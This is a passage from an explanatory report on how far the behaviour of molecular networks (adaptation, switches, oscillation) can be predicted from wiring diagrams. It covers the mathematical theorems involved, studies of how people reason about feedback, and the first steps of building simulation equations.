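Here τ sets B's lifetime, and G(C) describes how C affects B's production. As long as some B is present, B can settle only when G(C) = 1/τ, so C's steady level is the same whatever the input. A negative loop without this self-activation can adapt perfectly if its arrows represent enzyme actions, but not if they represent gene regulation. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic robust perfect adaptation achieved by negative feedback coupling*, later reported a synthetic circuit that adapts by combining negative feedback with weak, linear positive feedback.

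The exponent of 1 in B's self-activation is essential for adaptation. Shi and colleagues changed the parameters of one adapting circuit of this type, one at a time. Many could change by 50% with little effect on how closely the output returned to its earlier level, but changing this exponent by 10% spoiled the adaptation.

The rule for combining inputs also determines which feedforward loops can adapt. An incoherent feedforward loop can have four arrangements of signs. All four can adapt under the AND rule, three can if either activator is enough to turn a gene on, and only two can if activators and repressors compete for the same stretch of DNA. For the other two, a biologist cannot tell from the diagram alone whether the loop can adapt.

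### How bacteria adapt to an attractant

The best-studied natural case is chemotaxis in *E. coli*, the bacterium's way of steering towards food. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles in which it stops and changes direction. When it senses more of an attractant, it tumbles less often and so tends to keep swimming towards the source. If the attractant's concentration rises everywhere at once, the bacterium tumbles less often for a while and then returns to its earlier frequency.

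Active receptor complexes make the cell tumble, and the attractant inactivates them. The cell compensates by attaching methyl groups to the receptors, which helps them become active again. The enzyme CheR attaches these groups, and the enzyme CheB removes them. *Robustness in simple biochemical networks* (Barkai and Leibler, 1997) proposes a model with two central assumptions. CheR is saturated, so it works at a constant rate, and CheB acts only on active receptors.

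Hirono and colleagues give a short version of the equations. M is the amount of inactive methylated receptor, and M* is the amount of active methylated receptor:

dM/dt = k3 + k1·M* − k2·M

dM*/dt = k4 + k2·M − k1·M* − k5·M*

The attractant raises k1, the rate at which active receptors become inactive. The constants k3 and k4 are proportional to the amount of CheR, and k5 is proportional to the amount of CheB. Adding the two equations removes k1:

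d(M + M*)/dt = k3 + k4 − k5·M*

The total amount of methylated receptor therefore keeps changing until M* equals (k3 + k4)/k5, whatever the level of attractant. Yi, Huang and colleagues recognised this as integral feedback in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*.

The formula predicts that changing the amount of CheR or CheB will change how often the bacteria normally tumble, but that they will still return to that frequency after a change in attractant. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, found this when they varied the concentrations of the chemotaxis proteins. The steady behaviour and the adaptation time changed strongly, but the precision of adaptation did not.

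Alon and colleagues describe this robustness as "a direct consequence of the network's architecture". That is fair if the architecture includes the two assumptions about CheR and CheB, neither of which appears in a drawing with only pointed and barred arrows. If CheB also removed methyl groups from inactive receptors, at a tenth of the rate for active ones, doubling k1 from 1 to 2 would permanently lower M* from 0.83 to 0.77 (with k2, k3 and k5 equal to 1 and k4 equal to 0). Yi and colleagues identified four assumptions in the model, and relaxing any of them makes adaptation inexact.

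It is less clear how often cells use the feedforward mechanism. Although this mechanism outperformed integral feedback in Ma and colleagues' simulations, in 2009 they knew of no clear case of a living system using it to adapt well. They suggest that steep responses may partly explain this, because a Hill exponent above 1 helps saturate the enzymes for integral feedback but disrupts the proportionality that a feedforward loop needs.

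Singhania and Tyson reached a similar ranking using a different kind of equation and a program that simulated the evolution of networks. When mutations could change the arrows, networks with a negative feedback loop tended to acquire an incoherent feedforward loop, and some lost the negative feedback loop. The success of integral feedback in real bacteria suggests that these models leave out something that matters to evolution.

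### Networks of any size

Most networks in cells have far more than three nodes. Exhaustive searches soon become impractical, because five nodes already allow about 850 billion signed diagrams. Mathematicians have instead worked from a condition that every adapting network must meet.

For three nodes, let fB and fC be the right-hand sides of the rate equations for B and C. If the network has a stable steady state, a small change in the input leaves C's steady level unchanged when

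(∂fB/∂A)·(∂fC/∂B) − (∂fB/∂B)·(∂fC/∂A) = 0

Each derivative measures how strongly a quantity affects a rate of change. In integral feedback with saturated enzymes, ∂fB/∂B is zero and A does not act on B, so both products are zero. In an incoherent feedforward loop, the products are nonzero but cancel. For the sniffer, with S, X and R in place of A, B and C, the left-hand side is 2 − 2R. This equals zero in the original version, where R settles at 1, but not when the cell also makes X at a constant rate.

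The number of terms in the condition grows quickly with the size of the network, and can reach 362,880 for ten nodes. *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size* (Araujo and Liotta, 2018) proved that the terms can sum to zero for every input, without fine-tuning, only if the network consists of two kinds of module. Opposer modules are feedback structures that generalise integral feedback, and balancer modules are sets of parallel routes that generalise the incoherent feedforward loop. A network needs at least five nodes to combine the two, so Ma and colleagues could not have found such a combination.

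The proof largely rules out a missed third mechanism, at least for perfect adaptation. But it doesn't let anyone predict adaptation from a diagram, because the structures are necessary but not sufficient. Certain nodes must have rate equations of a special form, as B does in the examples above. The network must also have a stable steady state, and Araujo and Liotta acknowledge that its negative loops could make it oscillate or behave chaotically instead.

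One more arrow can also destroy adaptation. In *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023), which extends the result to individual chemical reactions, Araujo and Liotta describe two proteins that bind and eliminate each other:

dX1/dt = k1·R − k2·X1·X2

dX2/dt = k3 − k2·X1·X2

At steady state the two binding terms are equal, so R must equal k3/k1. If another protein, X3, also promotes the production of X2, R settles at (k3 + k4·X3)/k1, which varies with X3. R can adapt again only if further interactions hold X3 steady.

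Adaptation can also depend on what the network exchanges with its surroundings. Franco and Velázquez (2026), in *The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems*, studied networks in which every reaction can run both ways and each rate is proportional to the amounts of the reacting molecules. If such a network exchanges only the signal, it cannot adapt robustly unless the signal and the response are made of entirely separate ingredients. Some networks that exchange other substances can adapt robustly. By contrast, opening the phosphorylation cycle described earlier to a flow of enzymes made a switch impossible.

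Hirono and colleagues asked which cases of adaptation occur whatever form the rate equations take. Their method finds all of these cases from a list of the reactions. The sniffer's adaptation is not among them, because it depends on exact proportionality, but the chemotaxis network's is. For chemotaxis, they had already built the assumptions about CheR and CheB into the list by writing methylation as production at a constant rate and letting CheB act only on active receptors. How much can be inferred from structure therefore depends on how much of the chemistry the drawing includes.

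The method also predicted that changing the amounts of certain enzymes in yeast would have no lasting effect on the rate at which the cells make ethanol. In earlier experiments, raising the amounts of four of these enzymes between 7.5-fold and 13.9-fold had changed that rate by no more than 7%. For three other enzymes, the structure allowed an effect but did not determine whether production would rise or fall. Raising the amount of one of them, phosphofructokinase-1, increased ethanol production by 30% with oxygen and 6% without, while raising either of the other two reduced it by more than 10%.

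## What can be concluded from the diagram alone?

Mathematicians have proved several results about networks that hold for every choice of parameters. Most rule out a behaviour, and a few guarantee one. These results are the best evidence against the view that little can be learned about dynamics from a diagram. However, each applies only if the diagram includes certain information, which many published diagrams leave out.

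In a network with no feedback loops, each quantity depends only on those upstream of it. If each one settles when its regulators are constant, they settle one after another, and the network ends in a single steady state. Ahnert and Fink's feed-forward loops behaved this way under every set of rules. Switches and sustained oscillations therefore need feedback, and the signs of the loops limit which of the two can occur.

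### Thomas's rules

In 1981 the biologist René Thomas proposed two rules, which Richard and Comet (2010), in *Stable periodicity and negative circuits in differential systems*, state precisely:

- **Positive-loop rule:** if a network has several stable states, it contains a positive loop.
- **Negative-loop rule:** if a network has a stable oscillation, it contains a negative loop that runs through at least two nodes.

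Two genes are enough to show why the positive-loop rule holds. Suppose that x activates y, y represses x, and neither activates itself. The steady level of y rises with x, while the steady level of x falls as y rises. On a graph of y against x, one of these curves rises and the other falls, so they cross at most once, whatever their shapes. If the two genes repress each other instead, both curves fall, and they can cross three times.

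In *Graphic requirements for multistationarity*, Soulé (2003) proved the rule for any number of nodes, using a theorem from mathematical economics about when a set of functions can take the same values twice. The proof covers both stable and unstable steady states, under two conditions. The steady states must be nondegenerate, which excludes borderline cases such as the point where a stable and an unstable state merge. The range of allowed concentrations must also have no edge, although real concentrations have one at zero. Soulé gives an example with no positive loop and two steady states, both on that edge. This exception cannot arise if every molecule has its own removal term and the drawing omits removal, as most drawings do.

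*The Planar Case of Thomas' Positive Circuits Conjecture* (Katz, 2025) relaxes the condition about borderline cases for some two-variable networks. The extension is modest because it also requires certain signs to stay fixed.

The negative-loop rule took longer to prove. In *Attractors in coherent systems of differential equations* (2007), Angeli, Hirsch and Sontag note that earlier proofs covered only a narrower class of networks, and they show that a network with only positive loops cannot settle into oscillation or chaos. Richard and Comet then proved the rule for networks in which an arrow's sign can change with the concentrations. *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks* (2009) proves a version for models in which genes switch between discrete levels.

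The negative loop does not have to be complete at any one moment. Richard and Comet built a two-variable system in which x₂ activates x₁ and x₁ inhibits x₂, but never at the same concentrations. The system has a stable oscillation, even though a drawing of the influences active at any single state would contain no loop between the two variables. The rule holds only for a drawing that combines the influences from all states.

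Neither rule works in reverse. In the earlier examples, some positive loops had a single steady state and some negative loops settled. The general reason, according to *Mathematical approaches to differentiation and gene regulation*, is that a loop's influence on the network depends on the strength of its interactions.

The rules are still useful for finding errors in a drawing. If an experiment shows that a cell has two stable states but the drawing has no positive loop, the drawing is incomplete. The usual drawing of the two-site phosphorylation cycle is incomplete in this way. A delay can also hide a loop of two or more nodes. The drawing of a self-repressing gene that oscillates because of a delay has no such loop, but a fuller drawing would show the intermediate steps as nodes.

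### How often the rules settle the matter

The positive-loop rule is of little use for networks of chemical reactions, because almost all of them contain positive loops. If A and B bind to form C, more A leaves less free B and vice versa, so A and B inhibit each other. If C can also fall apart, A and C activate each other.

In *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels*, Baudier, Fages and Soliman (2018) tested stricter versions of the rule on 506 networks from BioModels, a public database of published models. Soliman had proved that some positive loops cannot produce several steady states. These include loops that use one reaction twice, loops that use a reaction and its reverse, and loops that contain every molecule in a fixed total.

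Another test reverses the signs of all arrows into some of the nodes. This amounts to multiplying those nodes' rate equations by −1, which changes the dynamics but not the steady states. If even one such reversal leaves no relevant positive loop, the original network cannot have several steady states. The last test swaps the equations of two nodes, which also leaves the steady states unchanged.

| Test | Networks in which it excludes several steady states | Largest such network |
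|---|---|---|
| no positive loop at all | 48 (9%) | 18 species |
| no positive loop of a relevant kind | 105 (21%) | 46 species |
| also allowing sign reversals | 160 (32%) | 54 species |
| also allowing one swap | 180 (36%) | 54 species |

The tests succeeded mainly on small models, and the largest network in the database had 430 species. For 64% of the networks, the tests did not determine whether several steady states are possible. Baudier and colleagues also found 70 networks (14%) with no negative loop, which therefore cannot have a stable oscillation.

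These results apply to the published equations and not necessarily to the cell. One model, with 33 species, 42 reactions and many feedback loops, describes how a hormone activates the protein ERK. The tests prove that this model cannot have several steady states. But it uses simple enzyme formulas that leave out the enzyme-protein complexes. Baudier and colleagues show that for a two-site phosphorylation cycle, this simplification removes the possibility of several steady states. The tests can therefore give different results for the same biological process, depending on how a modeller writes the equations.

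### What more a single ring can tell us

Structure determines more of the behaviour if the whole network is one ring, with each node acting only on the next. Mallet-Paret and Smith proved that the long-run motion of a ring with negative feedback is as simple as that of a two-variable system, which rules out chaos. *Structural stability for the bidirectional cyclic negative feedback systems* (2025) describes this result and studies rings in which each node also acts on the one before it.

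If each gene also switches abruptly between on and off at a threshold, a negative ring of three or more genes has exactly one stable oscillation, and a negative ring of two genes settles. Farcot and Gouzé (2018) proved this in *Periodic solutions of piecewise affine gene network models*, allowing each protein to have its own removal rate. The result agrees with the earlier calculation for three repressors, because an abrupt switch has an extremely high gain at its threshold. However, the proof assumes a steepness that the arrows don't show, and few natural networks consist of a single ring.

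### The deficiency zero theorem

Chemical reaction network theory starts from a list of reactions instead of a drawing of activations and inhibitions. In this theory, a complex is whatever stands at either end of a reaction arrow. For the reaction in which A and B reversibly form C, the complexes are A + B and C. A linkage class is a group of complexes that reaction arrows connect, and here there is one. Buxton, Craciun and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly reversible deficiency zero realizations of reaction networks*, define the deficiency of a network as

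δ = (number of complexes) − (number of linkage classes) − s

where s is the number of independent ways in which the reactions can change the amounts of the molecules. Binding removes one A and one B and adds one C. The reverse reaction undoes that change, so s = 1. The deficiency is therefore 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

The theorem also requires the network to be weakly reversible, meaning that every reaction is part of a closed path of reaction arrows. A reaction that can run in both directions meets this condition. Finally, the rates must follow mass action, meaning that each rate is proportional to the product of the amounts of the reacting molecules.

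If all three conditions hold, then for any rate constants and any set of fixed totals, the network has exactly one steady state in which every molecule is present, and that state is stable. Such a network can't act as a switch or sustain an oscillation.

In the example, the totals A + C and B + C are fixed. Suppose both are 2. If the two rate constants are equal, the steady state satisfies (2 − C)² = C, so A, B and C are all 1. (The equation's other solution, C = 4, would make A and B negative.) Doubling the binding rate raises C to 1.22 and lowers A and B to 0.78, but there is still only one steady state. The positive-loop rule cannot exclude a second steady state here, because this network has positive loops.

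If the reverse reaction is missing, the deficiency is still zero but the network is no longer weakly reversible. *Product-form Poisson-like distributions and complex balanced reaction systems* (2015) states the other half of the theorem, that such a network has no steady state in which every kind of molecule is present. Here, A and B keep binding until one runs out.

The theorem guarantees that the network returns to its steady state after a small disturbance. Mathematicians have long conjectured that it also reaches that state from every starting point where all the molecules are present. According to Buxton and colleagues, there are proofs for networks with s less than 3 and a proposed proof for the general case.

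The two-site phosphorylation cycle, for example, falls outside the theorem. With its enzymes written out, it has ten complexes, two linkage classes, nine molecular species and three fixed totals, so s = 9 − 3 = 6 and the deficiency is 10 − 2 − 6 = 2. The cycle is not weakly reversible either. The theorem therefore does not rule out the two stable states that Markevich and colleagues found, but it does not predict them.

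*Computing Weakly Reversible Linearly Conjugate Chemical Reaction Networks with Minimal Deficiency* (2012) explains that the deficiency of a weakly reversible network is the number of independent conditions that the rate constants must meet for each complex to form as fast as it is used up at the steady state. If they meet these conditions, the same guarantee of a single stable state applies.

### Which real networks meet its conditions

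Johnston and Burton (2018), in *Computing Weakly Reversible Deficiency Zero Network Translations Using Elementary Flux Modes*, analysed 508 networks from BioModels. Their figures imply that at least 142 (28%) were weakly reversible and had deficiency zero as published. But they checked only the networks' structure, and many published models do not use mass-action kinetics.

The toggle switch's reactions make X from nothing and remove it, and do the same with Y. The complexes are "nothing", X and Y, all in one linkage class, and s = 2. The deficiency is therefore 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 and the network is weakly reversible, yet it can have two stable states. The theorem does not apply because each protein's production rate depends on the other protein through a Hill function, which is not mass action. The figure of 28% therefore probably overstates how many of the published models the theorem covers.

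Large networks are also unlikely to have deficiency zero by chance. *Deficiency zero for random reaction networks under a stochastic block model framework* (2020) reports a threshold for random networks with n species and at most two molecules in each complex. As n grows, deficiency zero becomes almost certain if the chance of a reaction between any two complexes is far below 1/n³, and almost impossible if it is far above. For 100 species, a chance of 1/n³ gives about 13 reactions. Real networks are not random, but they usually have many more reactions than that.

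Buxton and colleagues extended the theorem to networks that don't meet its conditions but always have the same rate equations as one that does. For example, suppose a cell makes X at a constant rate a, and when two molecules of X meet, one is destroyed. The equation is dx/dt = a − b·x². This network has deficiency 1 and is not weakly reversible. But a network in which pairs of X appear from nothing and disappear again, at half those rates, has the same equation and meets the theorem's conditions. The original network therefore has a single stable state for all values of a and b. Their algorithm finds such a network if one exists for every choice of rate constants, and they prove that there can be only one.

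### Finding a switch from a response curve

The results so far require no measurements. In 2004, Angeli, Ferrell and Sontag published a method that uses the signs of the arrows and one measured curve to determine how many steady states a network has and which are stable, without determining its rate constants. Rozum and Albert explain the method in their 2022 review, *Leveraging network structure in nonlinear control*.

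The network must be monotone, meaning that all paths in the diagram from one node to another have the same sign, apart from each molecule's effect on its own removal. Raising one quantity then pushes each of the others in only one direction, if it affects them at all. Two genes that repress each other form a monotone network, but a network with a negative loop or an incoherent feedforward loop is not monotone.

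The experimenter cuts the feedback by holding one quantity at a chosen level, lets the rest of the network settle, and records the level that the held quantity would reach if it were free to respond. For the toggle equations used earlier, with n = 2 and a = 3, four such measurements would give:

| Level at which x is held | Level at which y settles | Level that x would reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.88 | 0.32 |
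| 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 1.62 |
| 3.0 | 0.30 | 2.75 |

A steady state of the uncut network is a level that x would reach when held at that same level. x would rise in the first and third rows and fall in the second and last, so the curve must pass through at least three steady states between 0.2 and 3. The one between 1.0 and 1.5 is unstable, because x would move away from it in either direction. The calculation in the section on switches put the three at 0.38, 1.21 and 2.62. This table alone is enough to conclude that the network is bistable, without knowing n or a.

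The experimenter can also use a full curve to predict bifurcations. If the production rate of x changes by some factor, every value on the curve changes by the same factor. The scaled curve has three steady states when the factor is between 0.90 and 1.18. These limits correspond to production rates of 2.70 and 3.54, the thresholds of the toggle's hysteresis loop.

These conclusions depend on the signs in the diagram. The ring of three repressors with n = 2 and a = 5 oscillates if the equations include messenger RNA and settles if they leave it out, although its response curve is the same in both cases. A monotone network can't have a stable oscillation, so an experimenter can rule one out without knowing how fast the network's parts respond.

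According to Rozum and Albert, researchers have applied the method to the bacterial genes for digesting lactose, a daily clock and a chain of signalling enzymes. They add that many molecular networks are not monotone as a whole. In the BioModels sample, at most about 14% could be monotone, because the rest contain negative loops. Parts of a larger network may still be monotone, and experimenters can sometimes remove a negative loop, as Sha and colleagues did by using indestructible cyclin.

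### Controlling a network through a few nodes

A feedback vertex set is a group of nodes whose removal breaks every loop in a network. In the three-gene drawing at the start, where X activates Y, both activate Z, and Z inhibits X, both loops run through X and Z. Removing either of those genes is therefore enough, but removing Y leaves the loop between X and Z intact. A gene that activates itself must be in any such set.

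Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues showed in 2013 that these nodes determine the network's long-run behaviour. If two copies of a network eventually have the same values at the feedback vertex set, all their other nodes end up matching too. An experimenter can therefore tell which stable state or oscillation a network is in by watching only those nodes.

An experimenter can use the same fact to control the network. Forcing the nodes in the set to their values in a chosen stable state brings the other nodes to that state as well. In the toggle switch with n = 2 and a = 3, holding x at 2.62 brings y to 0.38 from any starting level, and both stay there after the experimenter stops holding x. To put the network into an oscillation, the experimenter must make the forced nodes follow the values they take over time in that oscillation.

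Rozum and Albert explain that this works for any rate equations that are consistent with the drawing and keep the quantities within limits. The drawing does not need signs, but it must include every loop. Every network has a feedback vertex set, so practicality depends on how many nodes the set contains and whether anyone can control them. The drawing doesn't show what values to impose on those nodes, so someone has to measure the values in the target state.

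Partial control of the nodes may not be enough to move a network from one state to another. Rozum and Albert modelled two proteins, x and y, that inhibit each other, with an outside signal that can weaken y's production only by lowering the level of a third molecule. In the diagram, y is a feedback vertex set. If the signal can lower the third molecule by at most a quarter, it cannot move the network out of the state with high y and low x. If it can lower the molecule by three quarters, it can switch the network to the opposite state.

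## How well do people predict behaviour from a diagram?

So far, this report has always used a calculation or an experiment to establish what a network does. A biologist predicting behaviour from a diagram may have neither. If people predict wrongly even when they have every number they need, measuring more parameters will not be enough to correct them.

No published experiment appears to have tested how well biologists can predict from a pathway diagram whether a network will settle, switch, oscillate or adapt. Psychologists and management researchers have run related tests with shops, bathtubs, supply chains and pulleys. All the experimental results in this section come from such tests, so applying them to molecular networks is an inference.

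### Judging a total from what flows in and out

The level of a protein rises as long as production exceeds removal, even if production is already falling. In 2000, Booth Sweeney and Sterman tested whether people understand this kind of accumulation. They gave graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub with graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch the amount of water in the tub. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), who set out to find out why people struggle with such tasks, report in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* that fewer than half of the students sketched it correctly.

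Cronin and colleagues gave 173 students on a graduate course at MIT a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All the students had taken calculus. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most people left, but only 44% could say when the store held the most people, and 31% when it held the fewest.

The task requires no arithmetic. More people entered than left until minute 13, and more left than entered after that, so the store was fullest at minute 13. The later losses were clearly larger than the earlier gains, so it was emptiest at the end. The most common wrong answers were minute 8 for the fullest, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, and minute 17 for the emptiest, when departures exceeded arrivals by the most. About 30% of the students gave each of these answers.

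The team then varied the task to test other explanations, such as trouble with graphs or lack of effort.

| Participants | Version of the task | Correct on "most in store" | Correct on "fewest in store" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 graduate students | line graph, 30 minutes | 44% | 31% |
| 78 graduate students | table of numbers, 12 minutes | 54% | 45% |
| 47 undergraduates | store, bathtub or two moving cars | 28% | 26% |
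| 32 undergraduates | free to leave early once correct (first attempt) | 16% | 13% |
| 37 undergraduates | simple graph, after a warm-up exercise | 27% | 38% |

The students in the second row had every number in front of them and could have kept a running total, yet about half still got each question wrong. (The undergraduates came from other universities, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the graduate students.)

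The 32 undergraduates who could leave early did no better on their first attempt than a group with no such incentive. After each attempt they learned which answers were wrong. On each question, just over 80% were right by the sixth attempt, and the rest were still wrong when the hour ran out.

In the warm-up exercise, ten people entered an empty store every minute and five left. Participants had to write down how many were inside after each of the first five minutes. Eighteen of the 37 got this wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. The exercise seemed to help a little, since a similar group without it scored only 8% and 16% on the main questions.

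Cronin and colleagues had 282 MIT students graph the number of people in a store over time, given one of eight patterns of arrivals and departures. Overall, 54% drew the right shape, ranging from 83% when both flows were constant to 19% when arrivals followed an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71% had the same shape as the inflow or the net inflow. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a graph of a quantity should look like the graph of whatever flows into it.

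Some errors in tasks like these may come from the wording. In *Balancing Bathtubs in Math Class*, Jensen (2005) split a bathtub task and a task about rabbits and foxes into separate skills and tested first-semester engineering students on them. Many of the students misunderstood some of the questions. But misreading would not easily explain why so many people drew the same wrong shape.

The correlation heuristic would seriously mislead anyone reading a diagram of a negative feedback loop. In the ring of three repressors, at the threshold of oscillation, each protein's level peaks a sixth of a cycle after its production does. A reader who assumed that the two peak together would miss the delay that makes the oscillation possible. The mistake matters less for a short-lived protein, because rapid removal keeps its level close to what current production can sustain.

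### Running a system with feedback and delay

The department store has no feedback, because the number of people inside does not affect how many enter or leave. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) studied a system with feedback, a board game about selling beer. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each fills orders from stock and replaces it by placing orders that take weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case on backorder costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 onwards, and nothing else disturbs the system.

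In the 11 games that Sterman analysed, with 44 players, orders and stocks oscillated with an average period of 21 weeks. The swings grew along the chain towards the factory, whose orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Teams' costs were on average ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule with well-chosen parameters. The rule used only information that the players also had, so missing information does not explain the gap.

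Sterman fitted the same kind of rule to the players' decisions and estimated that they took account of only about a third of the beer they had already ordered. One factory player ignored those orders completely and reordered about two-thirds of the shortfall every week, and stock later climbed to 69 cases. Another counted everything on order, and that factory's orders varied less than the distributor's. Both players had the same position in the same supply chain, so a diagram of it would not have shown which factory would make the swings worse.

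After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch customer orders over time. Most drew a rise followed by a fall, and blamed the customers for their own results. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the oscillation. A biologist would make a similar mistake by looking for an outside rhythm to explain an oscillation that a cell's own feedback produces.

The players were trying to control the system, not predict its behaviour from a diagram. They also could not discuss their plans, and only the retailers saw what customers ordered. An earlier experiment by Sterman avoided the last two problems. Each player made investment decisions alone in a simulated economy, with perfect information and no time limit. Players still produced large cycles, although the inputs to the economy did not oscillate.

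### Why tracing works for a chain but not for a loop

Research on mechanical drawings gives a better idea of how people read diagrams. *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* describes work Hegarty published in 1992, in which people looked at drawings of pulley systems and answered questions such as whether a certain pulley would turn clockwise when someone pulled the rope. They took longer to answer about pulleys further from the pulled end. They looked at the pulley in question and at earlier parts of the system, but not at later ones. People worked out the motions one at a time, even though all the parts of a real pulley system move at once.

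This method strains memory, as Hegarty describes in *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*. People with weaker spatial skills mostly made errors about parts late in the chain, and those who made notes on the drawing made fewer errors. A computer model of the task could work through a two-pulley system with room in memory for four parts, but with room for three only if it discarded parts it had finished with.

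People also use shortcuts. *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning* (Munoz Rubke et al., 2025) gives the example of an uncrossed belt, which turns both its pulleys in the same direction. With a row of gears, people tend to imagine each gear turning until they notice that neighbours always turn in opposite directions, and then use that rule instead. Counting the inhibitions along a path in a wiring diagram is a similar shortcut.

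Readers can trace a chain step by step because no later step changes an earlier one. If X activates Y and Y inhibits Z, then raising X raises Y and lowers Z. In a loop, the last step changes the starting point. For example, if gears A, B and C all mesh with one another and A turns clockwise, then B must turn anticlockwise, C clockwise, and A anticlockwise. A cannot turn both ways, so the gears jam.

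Tracing the ring of three repressors gives the same contradiction, because a rise in the first protein leads to a fall in the same protein. Both can happen, since the fall comes later, but the reader gets the same sequence of rises and falls whether the ring settles or oscillates. In a positive loop, a rise leads to a further rise. This suggests runaway change even in the pair of repressors with n = 1, which always returns to balance.

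Even with numbers, a reader who traces the ring one protein at a time can predict the wrong behaviour. The ring with n = 3 and a = 3 settles. Suppose a reader raises the first protein 1% above its steady level, works out where the second will settle, then the third, and then the first again. The first protein is 6% below its steady level after one trip round the ring and 41% above it after two, so the reader would conclude that the swings grow. In the actual equations, all three proteins change together and none has time to respond fully before the next one reacts, so the swings die away. One-at-a-time tracing predicts growing swings whenever the loop gain is above 1, but in this ring they grow only when it is above 8.

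Hegarty's experiments did not include feedback loops. Hegarty notes that people cannot work through some mechanical systems piece by piece, and that success with these depends especially strongly on spatial ability. There is good evidence that people trace drawings step by step, and the mathematics shows that this method fails for some loops. Nobody seems to have measured how often biologists make this error, or how often they notice it and calculate instead.

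### The dispute over causal-loop diagrams

System dynamics is a field that models organisations, economies and other systems with feedback. Its practitioners often draw causal-loop diagrams, in which arrows marked plus or minus join variables, much as in a wiring diagram. They have argued for decades about whether such a diagram is enough without a simulation.

The System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence* traces the argument to the early 1980s, when Eric Wolstenholme and others proposed that one might infer dynamics from qualitative maps. In 1990 Peter Senge's book *The Fifth Discipline* sorted certain problems into standard patterns called system archetypes. Some readers took this to mean they could find a solution without simulating anything.

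George Richardson pointed out in 1986 that the signs themselves can mislead. When births fall, the population keeps growing as long as births still outnumber deaths, but a plus sign on an arrow from births to population suggests that the population falls too. People made the same mistake about the department store, and here the notation encourages it.

Geoff Coyle defended diagrams by questioning the numbers used in simulations. Coyle (1999), in *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics*, challenged the tradition that only a fully quantified model can support an analysis or policy advice. The following year, Coyle asked whether some situations are so uncertain that we can't learn more from a model with numbers than from a diagram alone. Homer and Oliva (2001), in *Maps and models in system dynamics*, replied that simulation nearly always adds value. They wanted to return to the view of the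 field's founder, Jay Forrester, that any hypothesis about dynamics must pass the test of simulation.

Coyle (2001), in *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, said that the two sides largely agreed and differed mainly over how much worthwhile benefit quantification adds to a diagram. But Clancy and Zaini report continuing tension over whether causal-loop diagrams belong in the field at all.

Homer and Oliva have the better case when the aim is to predict behaviour. Coyle was right that a simulation with invented numbers can give a precise but wrong answer, but predicting from the diagram alone also requires assumptions about strengths and delays, which people usually leave unstated. A diagram can still be enough for other purposes, such as agreeing on which influences to study.

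### Does animation help?

An animation shows what a system does, so the viewer does not have to work it out. In a 2002 review, Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt found that when animations seemed to teach better than still pictures, the animations often contained extra information or were interactive. Berney and Bétrancourt's 2016 meta-analysis of 140 comparisons found a small average advantage for animation, about 0.23 standard deviations. These studies measured how well people learned the material they were shown. A biologist who has watched one network oscillate may still be unable to predict what a different one will do.

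Hegarty reports that people who cannot predict the path of a ball leaving a curved tube can sometimes tell whether an animation shows it correctly. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues concluded in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments* (1992) that animation produces accurate intuitions when only one dimension of the motion matters. In a feedback network, however, several quantities change at once and affect one another.

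Physical experience can also help. In experiments that Hegarty reviews, people were poor at judging how far they could tilt a wide glass and a narrow one before water poured out. When they closed their eyes and tilted an empty glass, they were almost always right. Nobody has handled proteins this way, so biologists probably don't have similar intuitions about them.

Interactive simulation is more promising in principle, but taking part in one is not enough. The beer game is an interactive simulation, and after about 36 rounds most players still blamed the customers. Players could not go back to the same starting point, change one decision rule and run the game again. With an interactive model of a gene network, a user can change one parameter, keep the diagram and the starting levels fixed, and compare the two results.

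## What must be added to a diagram to find the behaviour?

To simulate a network, a modeller has to supply what the wiring diagram leaves out. Gómez-Schiavon and colleagues describe the steps in their guide for biologists. The modeller decides which molecules to include, chooses a rate law for each interaction, writes the equations, and measures, fits or samples the parameters. These steps must be done before anyone can calculate what the network does and compare the result with an experiment.

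### From drawing to equations

A cell contains thousands of kinds of molecules, so a modeller has to leave most of them out. *Mitotic kinase oscillation governs the latching of cell cycle switches*, a model of division in budding yeast, leaves out the role of a protein called Cdc20 in destroying other proteins. Good evidence supports this choice, because yeast cells can live without Cdc20 if they also lack two of the proteins it helps destroy. Many omissions have weaker support. Gómez-Schiavon and colleagues advise modellers to write down every assumption, even those they know are false, such as the assumption that a circuit works in isolation from the rest of the cell.

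A small network from Tyson and colleagues illustrates the other steps. A protein R promotes its own production through an enzyme. R also promotes the production of X, which speeds up the removal of R. A signal S adds to R's production. The diagram has a positive loop and a negative loop, so under Thomas's rules it could switch, oscillate or do neither.

Each arrow needs a rate law. Mass action suits molecules that meet and react, while a Hill function or a similar curve can summarise several steps at once. Here X removes R by mass action, and the active fraction of the enzyme, E(R), follows an S-shaped curve. It is 0.05 when R is 0.2, 0.5 when R is 1, and 0.83 when R is 2. With the parameters that Tyson and colleagues chose, the equations are

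dR/dt = 4·E(R) + S − R − X·R

dX/dt = 0.1·R − 0.075·X

A computer simulates these equations in small time steps. If S is 0.2 and both R and X are 1, R rises at a rate of 0.2 and X at 0.025. After 0.1 time units, R is therefore about 1.02 and X about 1.0025, and the computer calculates new rates from those values. The result applies only to one starting point and one set of parameters. The simulation also treats concentrations as continuous quantities. If a cell has only a few copies of a molecule, modellers can instead use the Gillespie algorithm, which simulates individual reactions at random times.

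### Nullclines and phase planes

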